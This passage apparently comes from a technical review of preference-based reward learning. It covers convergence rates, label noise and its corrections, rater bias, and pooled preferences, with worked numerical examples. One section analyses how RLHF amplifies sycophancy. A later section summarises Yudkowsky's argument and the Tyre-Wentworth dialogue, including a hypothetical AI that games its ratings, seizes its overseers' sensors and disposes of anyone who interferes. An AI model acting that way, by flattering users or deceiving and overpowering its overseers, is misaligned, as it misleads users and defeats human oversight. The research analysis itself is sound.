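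The network avoids this shortage by treating the reward as a function of an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response together. It can then predict scores for responses that nobody compared. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in its reward gaps shrinks, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, like

n^(−(1 + a)s / (2(1 + a)s + 2d))

The number s measures how smooth the true reward is as a function of the embedding. The number a is between 0 and 1, and is higher when few of the pairs shown to raters have a lopsided vote.

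This is much slower than the linear rate, at which halving the error takes four times the data. With s = 2, a = 1 and an embedding of 10 numbers, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the error takes 128 times the data. With 1,000 numbers, it takes about 10^151 times. Embeddings from language models often have thousands of dimensions, so the theorem establishes consistency but cannot explain why reward models work with tens of thousands of comparisons. Perhaps the reward depends on only a few directions in the embedding, or is far smoother than in this example. Either would speed up learning, but someone would have to show that it holds for human preferences.

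The theorem also assumes a fixed embedding that contains everything relevant to the reward, and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model. The network must grow with the dataset in a prescribed way while most of its weights stay at zero, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. Even then, the bound on reward gaps holds over a large part of the embedding space but not for every response, so an optimiser can still find responses the bound does not cover.

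The bound on reward gaps contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), the same quantity that loosened the linear bound. Sun and colleagues conclude that raters should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. But when they sampled ten responses to each prompt and compared only the two in the middle of the ranking, the reward models often failed to improve the output. Comparing responses to different prompts then helped considerably. In the linear theory, a comparison is informative if the two answers differ in their features and the vote is still uncertain. The middle pairs may have worked poorly because two middling answers to the same prompt can have nearly the same features.

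### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the correct order, a property they call order consistency, because its purpose is to find good responses. The sizes of the reward gaps would then not need to be right, and any increasing transformation of the true reward would work equally well.

The paper concludes from this that a developer can train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response won or lost its comparison, and use the classifier's output as the reward, instead of fitting the gaps in reward between responses. In more than 12,000 runs, with six language models and existing reward models as simulated raters, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

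All these runs used best-of-N sampling, in which the policy produces N responses (500 here) and the system returns the one with the highest score. The argument is correct for this method. The policy in the earlier example answers "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time and "Zuma" 60%. With four samples, the system returns "Ramaphosa" whenever it appears at least once, which happens 87% of the time whether the fitted gap is 2 or 0.02.

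With a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on the size of the reward gap between answers as well as their order. At β = 1, shrinking the gap from 2 to 0.02 keeps the answers in the same order but lowers the optimal probability of "Ramaphosa" from 83% to 40.5%, close to its starting value.

A developer could correct a uniform shrinkage of reward gaps by lowering β, but order consistency also allows some gaps to shrink while others grow. Suppose a medical prompt has a dangerous answer with a true reward of −2 and a safe one with a true reward of 0. A prompt for a birthday message has two answers with true rewards of 0.1 and 0.3. A reward model that scores these four answers −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 2.1 ranks every pair correctly. If the starting policy is evenly split on both prompts and β = 1, the optimal policy under the true reward gives the safe medical answer 88% of the time and the better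 birthday message 55% of the time. Under the fitted reward, the optimal policy gives the safe medical answer 55% of the time and the better birthday message 88% of the time. Expected true reward therefore falls by 0.66 on the medical prompt and rises by 0.07 on the birthday prompt.

Lowering β far enough would push the policy towards the best answer on both prompts, but it would also remove the KL penalty's protection against overrated answers. The relevant result for KL-penalised training is therefore the convergence of reward gaps, and high accuracy in ranking pairs is weaker evidence of a good policy than it seems.

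### Accurate rankings that train slowly

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives only the answer with the highest reward, so the correct order of answers is enough to determine that policy. The size of the gaps between rewards still determines how long training takes to reach it. Policy gradient methods, such as proximal policy optimisation, move probability towards an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average. If the policy's likely answers all have nearly the same reward, the probabilities barely change.

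*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the reward variance. For answers that the policy samples for the same prompt, this is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score. In the "Ramaphosa" example, the variance is 0.96 when the gap is 2 and 0.000096 when the gap is 0.02, and the initial push towards "Ramaphosa" is a hundred times weaker in the second case.

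The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount provably grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards given to the policy's outputs, raised to the power −1/3. A reward model with a thousandth of the variance therefore raises the lower bound on training time tenfold. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are close to zero as well as the gradient, so training starts slowly and cannot quickly speed up. The theorem covers language models in general but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

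A second theorem, for a simpler class of policies with a separate parameter for each answer, shows that an accurate reward model doesn't guarantee fast improvement. For any starting policy, training with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly. The inaccurate model works because it scores one very good answer far above the rest, so its mistakes about the others have little effect.

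To see whether this happens in practice, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons. The fitted models learned from pairs of the policy's own answers, from the UltraFeedback dataset, or from a mixture of the two. The researchers also made a version of the true reward with its scores squeezed together but their order unchanged. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring variance.

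| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on existing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Fitted to an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to existing data only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

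Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a fitted model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

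These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. They caution that higher accuracy does not always mean less progress. The fitted models' advantage was also temporary, because in longer training their gains in true reward levelled off sooner and could turn into losses. In a separate comparison of four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise to match.

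Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but in real training, where the gradient is estimated from a sample of answers, it amplifies the sampling noise as much as the signal. In preliminary experiments, the scaling did not change the pattern of results.

The last two columns of the table show the coverage problem again. Of the three fitted models, the one fitted only to existing data was the most accurate on that data and the least accurate on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile gave poor results and tended to let the policy raise its score without improving the true reward. A developer who tests a reward model on a standard benchmark sees only its accuracy on existing data, and so would miss this problem. Which public reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained, so no single ranking of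 reward models can be right for every policy.

### A faster rate for a different target

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, but the policy's probabilities converge at about the same pace as in the linear case. This is because the bound measures error by the KL divergence between an ideal policy and the trained one, which behaves like a squared error when the two are close. For example, if the ideal policy picks one of two responses 50% of the time, the divergence is about 0.0008 when the trained policy picks it 52% of the time and about 0.0002 when it picks it 51% of the time. Four times the data therefore reduces the divergence to a quarter, but the error in the probabilities only to about half.

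The guarantee also requires that the ideal policy belong to a finite set of candidates and that the implied rewards be bounded. It depends on coverage too, meaning that a candidate that looks right on the compared responses must not be badly wrong on the responses the ideal policy would give.

The more unusual feature of this work is its target. Instead of a reward to maximise, it assumes an ideal policy π\* that raters reveal through their choices:

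P(A preferred to B) = π\*(A)^k / (π\*(A)^k + π\*(B)^k)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of k · log π\*. On this assumption, standard RLHF is inconsistent. Suppose k = 1 and the ideal policy answers "Ramaphosa" 80% of the time, while the starting policy does so 40% of the time. Unlimited data would give the correct reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. Optimising this reward with the KL penalty makes the policy answer "Ramaphosa" 73% of the time at β = 1 and 91% at β = 0.5. A β of 0.77 gives 80%, but a second prompt with the same ideal share and a starting share of 60% would need a β of 1.41. No single value works for both, and more comparisons can't help because the reward is already exact. The proposed correction removes this distortion by adding a term that favours spreading probability over several answers.

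Whether the distortion is a fault depends on what the developer wants. A developer who wants the highest true reward has no reason to aim for a policy that answers "Zuma" a fifth of the time. The assumption also ties the ideal policy closely to the votes. If 88 of a hundred raters choose "Ramaphosa", the ideal chatbot names the wrong president 12% of the time at k = 1 and about 2% of the time at k = 0.5. The comparisons fit both values equally well, so the developer has to choose k on other grounds.

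## Why random errors mostly cancel and systematic errors do not

The guarantees described so far hold when every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model. Real raters sometimes press the wrong button by accident, and some consistently favour the wrong kind of answer. Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different learned rewards, depending on which of these mistakes the raters made.

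### What flipped votes do to the reward

Take two answers, A and B, with a true reward gap of Δ in A's favour. Without errors, A receives a share σ(Δ) of the votes. Now suppose each vote has a chance ε of coming out reversed, whatever the answers contain. A then gets a vote when the rater prefers A and does not slip, or prefers B and does:

recorded share for A = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

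With ε = 0.2, an answer that is better by a gap of 2 gets 73% of the votes instead of 88%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.99 under the Bradley-Terry model. A gap of 1 shrinks to 0.57, a gap of 4 shrinks to 1.32, and very small gaps shrink to about 0.6 of their size. The estimated gap can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, because slips give even a much worse answer at least a fifth of the votes.

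Random errors cancel in the sense that, for any error rate ε below one half, the better answer still wins a majority of the recorded votes, and collecting more votes makes that majority easier to detect. A high proportion of votes for the worse answer is not an obstacle in itself. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model differed from what an error-free rater would have chosen. The trend predicted by the theory still appeared, although the theory guarantees it only with more comparisons than error-free labels would need.

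Flipped votes shrink the gaps between rewards, and no Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the resulting vote shares exactly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. After the flips, the votes imply a gap of 0.57 between each neighbouring pair, so the best and worst answers should be 1.14 apart, but their votes imply 0.99. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are spaced 0.52 apart. The model then predicts that the better answer wins 63% of votes in neighbouring pairs and 74% when the best faces the worst, while the recorded shares are 64% and 73%. This misfit is small, but the rewards have lost about half their scale.

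A smaller reward scale weakens optimisation when training includes a KL penalty. In the earlier example with a 40% starting share for "Ramaphosa", the optimal policy at β = 1 gives that answer 64% of the time with flips and 83% without them. Lowering β to 0.49 would restore the 83%. But a pair of answers with a true reward gap of 4 would need a β of 0.33, so no single value of β corrects every prompt. Flips shrink the largest reward differences most, such as the one between dangerous and safe medical advice.

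### When flips do change the order

If ε is exactly one half, the votes contain no information about which answer is better. If ε is above one half, the recorded majority favours the worse answer.

The order can also change when raters compare some pairs much more often than others. If they compare every pair equally often, the fit ranks answers by the share of votes they win, and flips lower the winners' shares without changing who is ahead. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which comparisons connect the answers. Suppose four answers, D, C, B and A, have true rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 5, and raters compare only C with D, B with C, and A with D. With ε = 0.2, each gap of 2 shrinks to 0.99, which puts B 1.97 above D. The gap of 5 between A and D shrinks to 1.36. The fitted reward therefore places B above A by 0.61, although A's true reward is higher by 1. Unlimited votes on the same three pairs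 would not change this.

Real datasets are nowhere near balanced, and the features that responses share may even out some of the distortion or add to it.

The flip rate may also depend on the direction of the vote. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a general model of this kind, in which each pair has its own two error rates. If e_A is the chance that a vote for A comes out reversed and e_B is the same chance for B, then

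recorded share for A = (1 − e_A)σ(Δ) + e_B(1 − σ(Δ))

Suppose the true reward of a careful bug fix is 1 higher than that of a quick one, so 73% of raters prefer the careful fix. Raters mistakenly reverse 40% of the votes for the careful fix, perhaps because its extra code looks like clutter at second glance, but only 5% of the votes for the quick fix. The careful fix then gets 45% of the recorded votes and loses, even though both error rates are below one half. Error rates below one half therefore guarantee the correct order only when errors are equally likely in both directions.

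### Repairing the estimate when the error rate is known

A developer who knows ε can undo the effect of the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for direct preference optimisation, and they note that the method also works for training a reward model. They replace the usual loss on each vote with

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(vote as recorded) − ε · loss(vote reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

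With ε = 0.2, each recorded vote counts as 1.33 votes for its answer and −0.33 for the other. If A received 73 of 100 votes, the corrected count is 73 · 1.33 − 27 · 0.33, or about 88, against 12 for B, so the fit recovers a gap of about 2. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the corrected loss, averaged over possible flips, equals the loss on the clean vote for any ε below one half.

The correction amplifies chance variation as well as signal. The bound on regret grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) when the policies' log-probabilities are linear in fixed features and the starting policy covers those features well. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, reaching the same bound takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. The increase can be larger for a single pair. At ε = 0.2, estimating a gap of 2 equally well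 takes about 5.2 times as many votes, because the votes were nearly unanimous before the flips added variation.

The correction is also sensitive to a wrong value of ε. Suppose the true ε is 0.2 and the true gap is 2. Assuming 0.1 gives an estimated gap of 1.30, and assuming 0.25 gives 3.10. At an assumed 0.3, the corrected share of votes for A exceeds 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and there is no finite estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their theorems and tune it by cross-validation in practice. In principle, the votes contain some evidence about ε, because only the right value makes the corrected gaps between A and B and between B and C sum to the gap between A and C. But this test assumes the Bradley-Terry model is otherwise exact. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also warns that methods that rely on estimated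 error rates can be brittle in reward modelling.

A more direct approach is to fit the formula for the recorded share, choosing the gap that makes the recorded votes, including the flipped ones, most probable. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss because it is biased, meaning that its average differs from the clean loss. With the right ε, however, its minimum still lies at the true gap, so it is consistent too. Their objection is more serious for label smoothing, which mixes the loss on the recorded vote with a small share of the loss on the reversed vote. This in effect applies the flips a second time. In the example it shrinks the estimated gap from 0.99 to 0.56, further from the true value of 2, so any benefit must come from something else, such as less overfitting to individual wrong labels.

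*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) avoids estimating ε by using a symmetric loss, one whose values for a gap and for the opposite gap always add up to the same constant. Flips then rescale the average loss and shift it by a constant, which leaves the minimum in place. But for a single pair, the minimum lies at an infinitely large gap in favour of the answer the majority prefers. A symmetric loss therefore preserves the order of the answers but not the sizes of the gaps between them, which matter when training includes a KL penalty.

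A developer who knows the raters' error rates can correct even one-sided errors. *CleanRM* (2026) proves that a corrected loss recovers the clean one on average when the two error rates vary from input to input, as long as they add up to less than 1 and the developer knows them. In the bug-fix example, they add up to 0.45, and the correction turns the recorded 45% back into 73%. But the raters' votes may not contain enough information to work out these rates.

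### A bias that fits the model perfectly

Suppose raters judge answers as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, except that they add a bonus b to any answer that flatters the user. Let f be 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for any other. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A) + b·f(A)] − [r(B) + b·f(B)])

If raters add a constant bonus b for a feature f to the true reward r, their votes follow an exact Bradley-Terry model with reward r + b·f. The maximum likelihood estimate is consistent for r + b·f and converges to it at the usual rate. The bonus can't be detected from the votes, because any other division of the same total into true reward and bonus would predict the same votes. Flipped votes are detectable because they make the implied reward gaps inconsistent, so that the gap from A to C no longer equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C.

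Suppose raters choose between a correct answer and a flattering falsehood, and the correct answer's true reward is higher by 0.6. Unbiased raters would choose the correct answer 65% of the time. If raters give flattery a bonus of 1, the learned gap is −0.4 and only 40% choose the correct answer. After 10,000 comparisons, the estimated gap is very precise, with a standard error of about 0.02, but it is about fifty standard errors from the true value.

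Adding more biased votes makes the wrong conclusion more likely. A single biased vote favours the falsehood 60% of the time, a majority of 101 votes does so about 98% of the time, and with 10,000 votes it is practically certain. A small number of reliable labels would be more useful. If a hundred raters with access to the facts made the same comparison, about 65 of them would choose the correct answer, give or take 5, which is clearly different from the 40 expected of biased raters. *CleanRM* also uses a few clean labels to correct a larger noisy set. Such labels are easy to find for questions with an answer key but much harder to find for advice.

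The change in sign then changes how the policy behaves after training. Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting policy gives the flattering falsehood 20% of the time and a correct answer the rest of the time.

| Raters | Share choosing the correct answer | Fitted gap | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 65% | 0.60 | 0.06% |
| 20% of votes flipped at random | 59% | 0.35 | 0.7% |
| 45% of votes flipped at random | 51% | 0.06 | 12% |
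| Bonus of 1 for flattery | 40% | −0.40 | 93% |

Even when raters flip 45% of their votes at random, training on unlimited comparisons still reduces flattery. The bonus has the same effect on this pair as reversing 38% of the votes for the correct answer and none of the other votes, so it does far more damage with fewer wrong labels.

A constant bonus reverses the order only where the true gap is smaller than the bonus. With a bonus of 0.3, the fitted gap would still be 0.3 in the right direction, and training would reduce flattery to 1.2%.

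### How optimisation amplifies the bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) generalise this example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They write β for the inverse of the KL penalty weight. This report converts their formulas so that β is the weight itself, and a larger β still means weaker optimisation.

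Their first theorem concerns any behaviour that a response may or may not show. Training to the optimum changes how often the policy shows it by

change = Cov(behaviour, exp(r̂/β)) / average of exp(r̂/β)

where r̂ is the fitted reward and both quantities refer to the starting policy's responses. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when responses that show it tend to have a larger exponential weight.

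If a share p of the starting responses show the behaviour, this becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here m₁ is the average weight of the responses that show it and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the flattery example, m₁ = exp(0.4/0.1) = 54.6, m₀ = 1 and p = 0.2. The change is 0.73, so flattery rises from 20% to 93%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) almost eliminates amplification when the starting policy is confident in the facts and rarely agrees with a mistake. Strong optimisation weakens this protection. If only 1% of the starting answers are flattering, training at β = 0.1 still raises the share to 36%.

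When optimisation is weak, the theorem reduces to comparing two averages. The change is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the mean reward gap, which is the difference in average fitted reward between agreeing and correcting responses. For the flattery example at β = 1, this approximation gives 6.4 percentage points, close to the exact value of 7.2.

Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the averages. Suppose every agreeing response has a fitted reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have 0 and the other 1% have 2. Agreement has a much higher average reward, so mild training increases it. But once β falls below about 0.22, the few high-scoring corrections gain enough weight that training reduces agreement. Similarly, a few unusually persuasive sycophantic responses could cause strong training to increase agreement even when the reward model favours correction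 on average.

For best-of-N sampling, a parallel theorem gives the change as N times the covariance between the behaviour and q^(N − 1), where q is the response's reward quantile, the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. In the flattery example, the system returns a flattering answer whenever at least one of the N samples is flattering, which happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen. Even a fitted gap of −0.001 would produce these rates.

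Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He writes the fitted reward as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that raters happen to favor. As the KL penalty shrinks, the spurious feature can dominate which responses the policy gives. He adds that the feature may be a reasonable sign of quality in the comparisons but stop being one later. For example, human-written answers with citations might have been more accurate, but a policy can learn to attach citations to any answer.

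Gans recommends a heavier KL penalty when developers suspect such a problem. When objectives may change, he also favours leaving the policy general and choosing among its outputs at deployment. Choosing among outputs doesn't help if the score used has the same bias, as the best-of-sixteen result shows.

### Which biased votes matter

To connect the amplification to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair they take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response, and then they average over pairs drawn from the starting policy:

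B = average of ln(P(agreeing preferred) / P(correcting preferred))

In the flattery example, B is ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4. If the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, B equals the mean reward gap, so a positive B means weak optimisation will increase sycophancy. Raters who like agreement can produce a positive B for users on both sides of a debate, so a dataset that represents both views equally would not remove the bias.

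B can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons, because log-odds heavily weight lopsided defeats. Suppose 80% of agreeing responses are mild and beat corrections 70% of the time, while the other 20% are grotesque and win only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses win 56% of the mixed comparisons, but B is −0.10. Shapira and colleagues prove that B can be negative even when agreeing responses win almost every vote.

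This offers limited protection, because training can drop the grotesque responses and keep the mild ones. In this example, agreement falls only when β is above about 17, where optimisation is extremely weak, and even then it barely falls. At β = 1, a starting share of 20% rises to 32%. A developer can therefore use a negative B to predict the direction of the first small step of training, but that direction can change soon afterwards.

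B can also mislead if the votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 but the fitted mean gap is −0.07. Their theorem for such cases guarantees a positive gap only if B exceeds the model's average error in predicting vote shares, divided by δ(1 − δ), where all the shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 3 percentage points and δ = 0.1, B has to exceed 0.33 for the guarantee to hold.

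They also conjecture that some raters may have this bias because agreement seems more supportive, and others because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason is important, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the fitted reward of responses that agree with false claims. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example this is 0.1 · ln 54.6 = 0.4, which equals the advantage that the raters' bias gave flattery. Flattery then stays at 20% instead of rising to 93%, but unbiased votes would have reduced it to 0.06%. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

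### Testing the prediction on real reward models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test and added a sign of what the user believed. In one version, the user suggests an answer, such as that unused muscle turns into fat, but admits to being unsure. In another, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

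For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all of them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Responses that corrected the user had the higher average score on most prompts, but responses that agreed with the user had the higher average on roughly 30–40%. That share was similar for reward models from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

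They next tested whether these scores predict behaviour. They divided the prompts by whether agreeing responses had the higher average score, then applied best-of-N sampling to a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. A version of the same language model trained with proximal policy optimisation was also more sycophantic than its starting policy.

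These results are better evidence for the link from the reward model to behaviour than for the link from raters to the reward model. The researchers measured the reward model's scores, not raters' votes, so the reward model could favour agreement because of its own errors rather than its raters' preferences. The two sets of instructions may also have led to differences in style, since responses written to support the user might sound more confident or encouraging, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. Agreeing with the user also doesn't always mean endorsing a falsehood here, because some prompt templates have the user suggest the correct answer and one sample question asks for the model's favourite colour.

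### Whether learning the raters' errors is fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, bases a much stronger claim on the same distinction. It is the twentieth item in his list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, discusses it in detail. The argument has five steps:

1. Human raters make systematic errors, which are regular enough to describe compactly.
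2. The best prediction of their ratings therefore includes a prediction of their errors.
3. A system that learns faithfully from ratings learns what raters approve of, and not what they were trying to convey.
4. A system that maximises this approval will look for cases that cause raters to make errors in its favour.
5. If a system both learns and maximises approval perfectly, the raters die.

The first step is an empirical claim about people. The second and third follow from the derivation above when the errors fit the reward model, the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough to represent the errors. With limited data, a network may fail to learn a rare or complicated bias, but that failure won't necessarily bring the learned reward closer to the true one.

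The formula for flipped votes suggests why neural networks can learn despite many random label errors but still be misled by systematic ones. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. If those twenty are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two of them, so the right digit is still the most common, with three labels out of 21. When wrong labels concentrate on one confusable category, accuracy holds up only while the correct label stays more common. If a rater favours flattery strongly enough, the wrong answer becomes the most common one, and the network's tolerance of noise then helps it learn that answer.

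Another difference is that testers grade a digit classifier on ordinary images that someone else chose, whereas RLHF makes overrated responses more common, as in the earlier examples of poor coverage.

Tyre accepts that ratings will contain systematic errors but asks why they would be catastrophic, since a reward that is slightly wrong in some places should lose only a little value there. Wentworth replies that the word "bias" suggests data that are nearly right, whereas human ratings are sometimes very far from what people want. He thinks an approximate reward is fine as long as it is approximately correct everywhere, except among outcomes that both it and the true reward score very low, where errors may not matter.

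Both positions are consistent with the earlier bound. If a policy always gives the answer with the highest fitted reward, its loss cannot exceed the error in the reward gap between that answer and the best one. If no answer's fitted reward is off by more than 0.1, the policy loses at most 0.2. With a constant bonus b for flattery, it loses at most b on any prompt. Tyre is therefore right that a small bias causes only a small loss, provided the bias is small for every answer the policy could choose. The bound also explains Wentworth's exception, because it doesn't include errors in the rewards of answers that are neither chosen nor best.

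A bias that looks small in the comparisons may become large when the reward is optimised. A bonus of 0.1 per extra paragraph changes few votes between answers of similar length, but it adds 5 to the reward of an answer with fifty extra paragraphs. Tyre describes an everyday example, in which he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day and ended up choosing lighter books. The page count had been a tolerable measure of useful reading until he began to optimise it.

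Tyre also suggests that a very large and varied set of examples might constrain the learned concept in every direction that matters, even if the concept never became exact. The coverage results give this some support, but varied comparisons bring the estimate closer only to the raters' judgement, including anything they consistently overrate.

The KL penalty limits the fourth step. Yudkowsky's argument assumes perfect maximisation, but under the penalty a rare response dominates only if its fitted advantage exceeds β · ln(1/starting share), as in the earlier case of an overrated answer. For a response that the starting policy gives once in a billion times, that threshold is about 21 at β = 1 and 2.1 at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore gives strong protection against such responses at β = 1 but little at β = 0.1. Flattery is common in the starting policy, so it needs hardly any advantage to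 dominate.

None of this mathematics establishes the fifth step. The theorems show which responses become more common, but not how bad those responses are or what the policy is able to do. In the flattery example, raising the share of falsehoods from 20% to 93% reduces the average true reward by 0.44, because each falsehood lowers the reward by 0.6. A fatal outcome requires assuming a system with far more power over its surroundings. Tyre describes one that seizes its overseers' sensors and makes everything look fine while it disposes of anyone who might interfere. He doubts that RLHF would produce such a system, because ratings reward doing well as well as appearing to do well. Wentworth expects that, under enough optimisation, the system would end up pursuing the rating process itself. They disagree about what goals a trained system acquires and how its behaviour carries over to new situations,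 which the statistics of preference votes cannot settle.

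## When raters disagree, see only part of the behaviour, or choose differently from the model

The fitted reward can be wrong even if every rater votes honestly and never clicks the wrong button. Raters may want different things, see only part of what the system did, or choose by a different rule from the one the fitting assumes. In each case the estimate still converges to a best-fitting reward, but that reward can rank answers differently from the true one.

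Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the best-fitting reward exactly. With unlimited data, they prove, fitting a Bradley-Terry model minimises

Σ (how often raters compare the pair) × KL(actual vote shares, predicted vote shares)

where the sum runs over all pairs and the KL divergence is zero only if the prediction is exact. When no reward can match every vote share, the fit gives up accuracy on rarely compared pairs to gain it on common ones. Two developers who consult the same raters but show them different pairs can therefore end up with different rewards, however much data they collect.

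A perfect fit doesn't prove that the reward is right either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two sources. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the preferred source to its probability under the rejected source. Suppose a developer skips the raters and labels every answer from a strong model as preferred to every answer from a weak one. If the strong model uses bullet points 60% of the time and the weak one 20%, a reward model whose only input is the formatting gives answers with bullet points a reward 1.79 higher than answers without them. It fits exactly, even though nobody expressed a preference for bullet points.

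### Averaging over people who disagree

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by a reward gap of 1, and the other 30% prefer B by a gap of 5. Each of them follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. A then gets 73% of the majority's votes and 0.7% of the minority's:

share for A = 0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−5) = 0.514

A wins 51% of the comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.055 higher than B's. But B's average reward is 0.3 · 5 − 0.7 · 1 = 0.8 higher than A's. If the starting policy is evenly split between A and B and β is 0.1, training on the fitted reward makes the policy answer A 63% of the time. Training on the average reward would reduce that to 0.03%.

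The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the vote because a rater can't choose B with probability above 1. If the minority's gap were 50 instead of 5, A's share would fall only from 51.4% to 51.2%, while B's average advantage would rise from 0.8 to 14.3.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, use the same effect to prove that no algorithm can recover the average reward for every population, even from infinite data. The proof compares two populations:

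- In the first, everyone prefers B by ln 2, or about 0.69, so A gets a third of the votes.
- In the second, half the people prefer B by an enormous gap and practically never vote for A. The other half prefer A by about 0.69 and vote for it two thirds of the time. A again gets a third of the votes overall. (The proof adjusts the last gap slightly to make the shares match exactly.)

An algorithm that sees only the votes must return the same reward for both populations. In the first, B is better on average by 0.69. In the second, B's average advantage is about half the gap, which can be as large as we like. The algorithm's answer must therefore be far from the average advantage in at least one population.

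In that proof B is better on average in both populations, so only the size of its advantage can't be recovered from the votes. In other cases, the votes don't even determine which option is better on average. The 70/30 population above produces the same votes as one in which everybody prefers A by 0.055, yet B is better on average in the first and A in the second. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a similar result for raters who never err. They show that any deterministic algorithm that learns from pooled comparisons gets the average ranking wrong for at least one population.

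### Pooled votes and the Borda count

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, pooled learning recovers the ranking given by the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower. When raters compare answers, an answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers. Their theorem assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

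At the minimum of the log-likelihood loss, no small change in an answer's score reduces the loss. This requires the model's predicted average win rate for that answer to equal the actual one. Predicted win rates rise with the score, so answers with higher actual win rates must have higher scores. If a penalty is added to keep scores finite, the predicted and actual rates can differ slightly, but the order of the scores stays the same.

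The Borda order matches the order of average rewards if each rater's deviations from the average are random, independent from one answer to the next, and equally spread for every answer. Deviations are then as likely to favour A over B as B over A. The 70/30 population does not meet this condition, because the majority's gap differs from the average gap by 1.8 in one direction and the minority's by 4.2 in the other.

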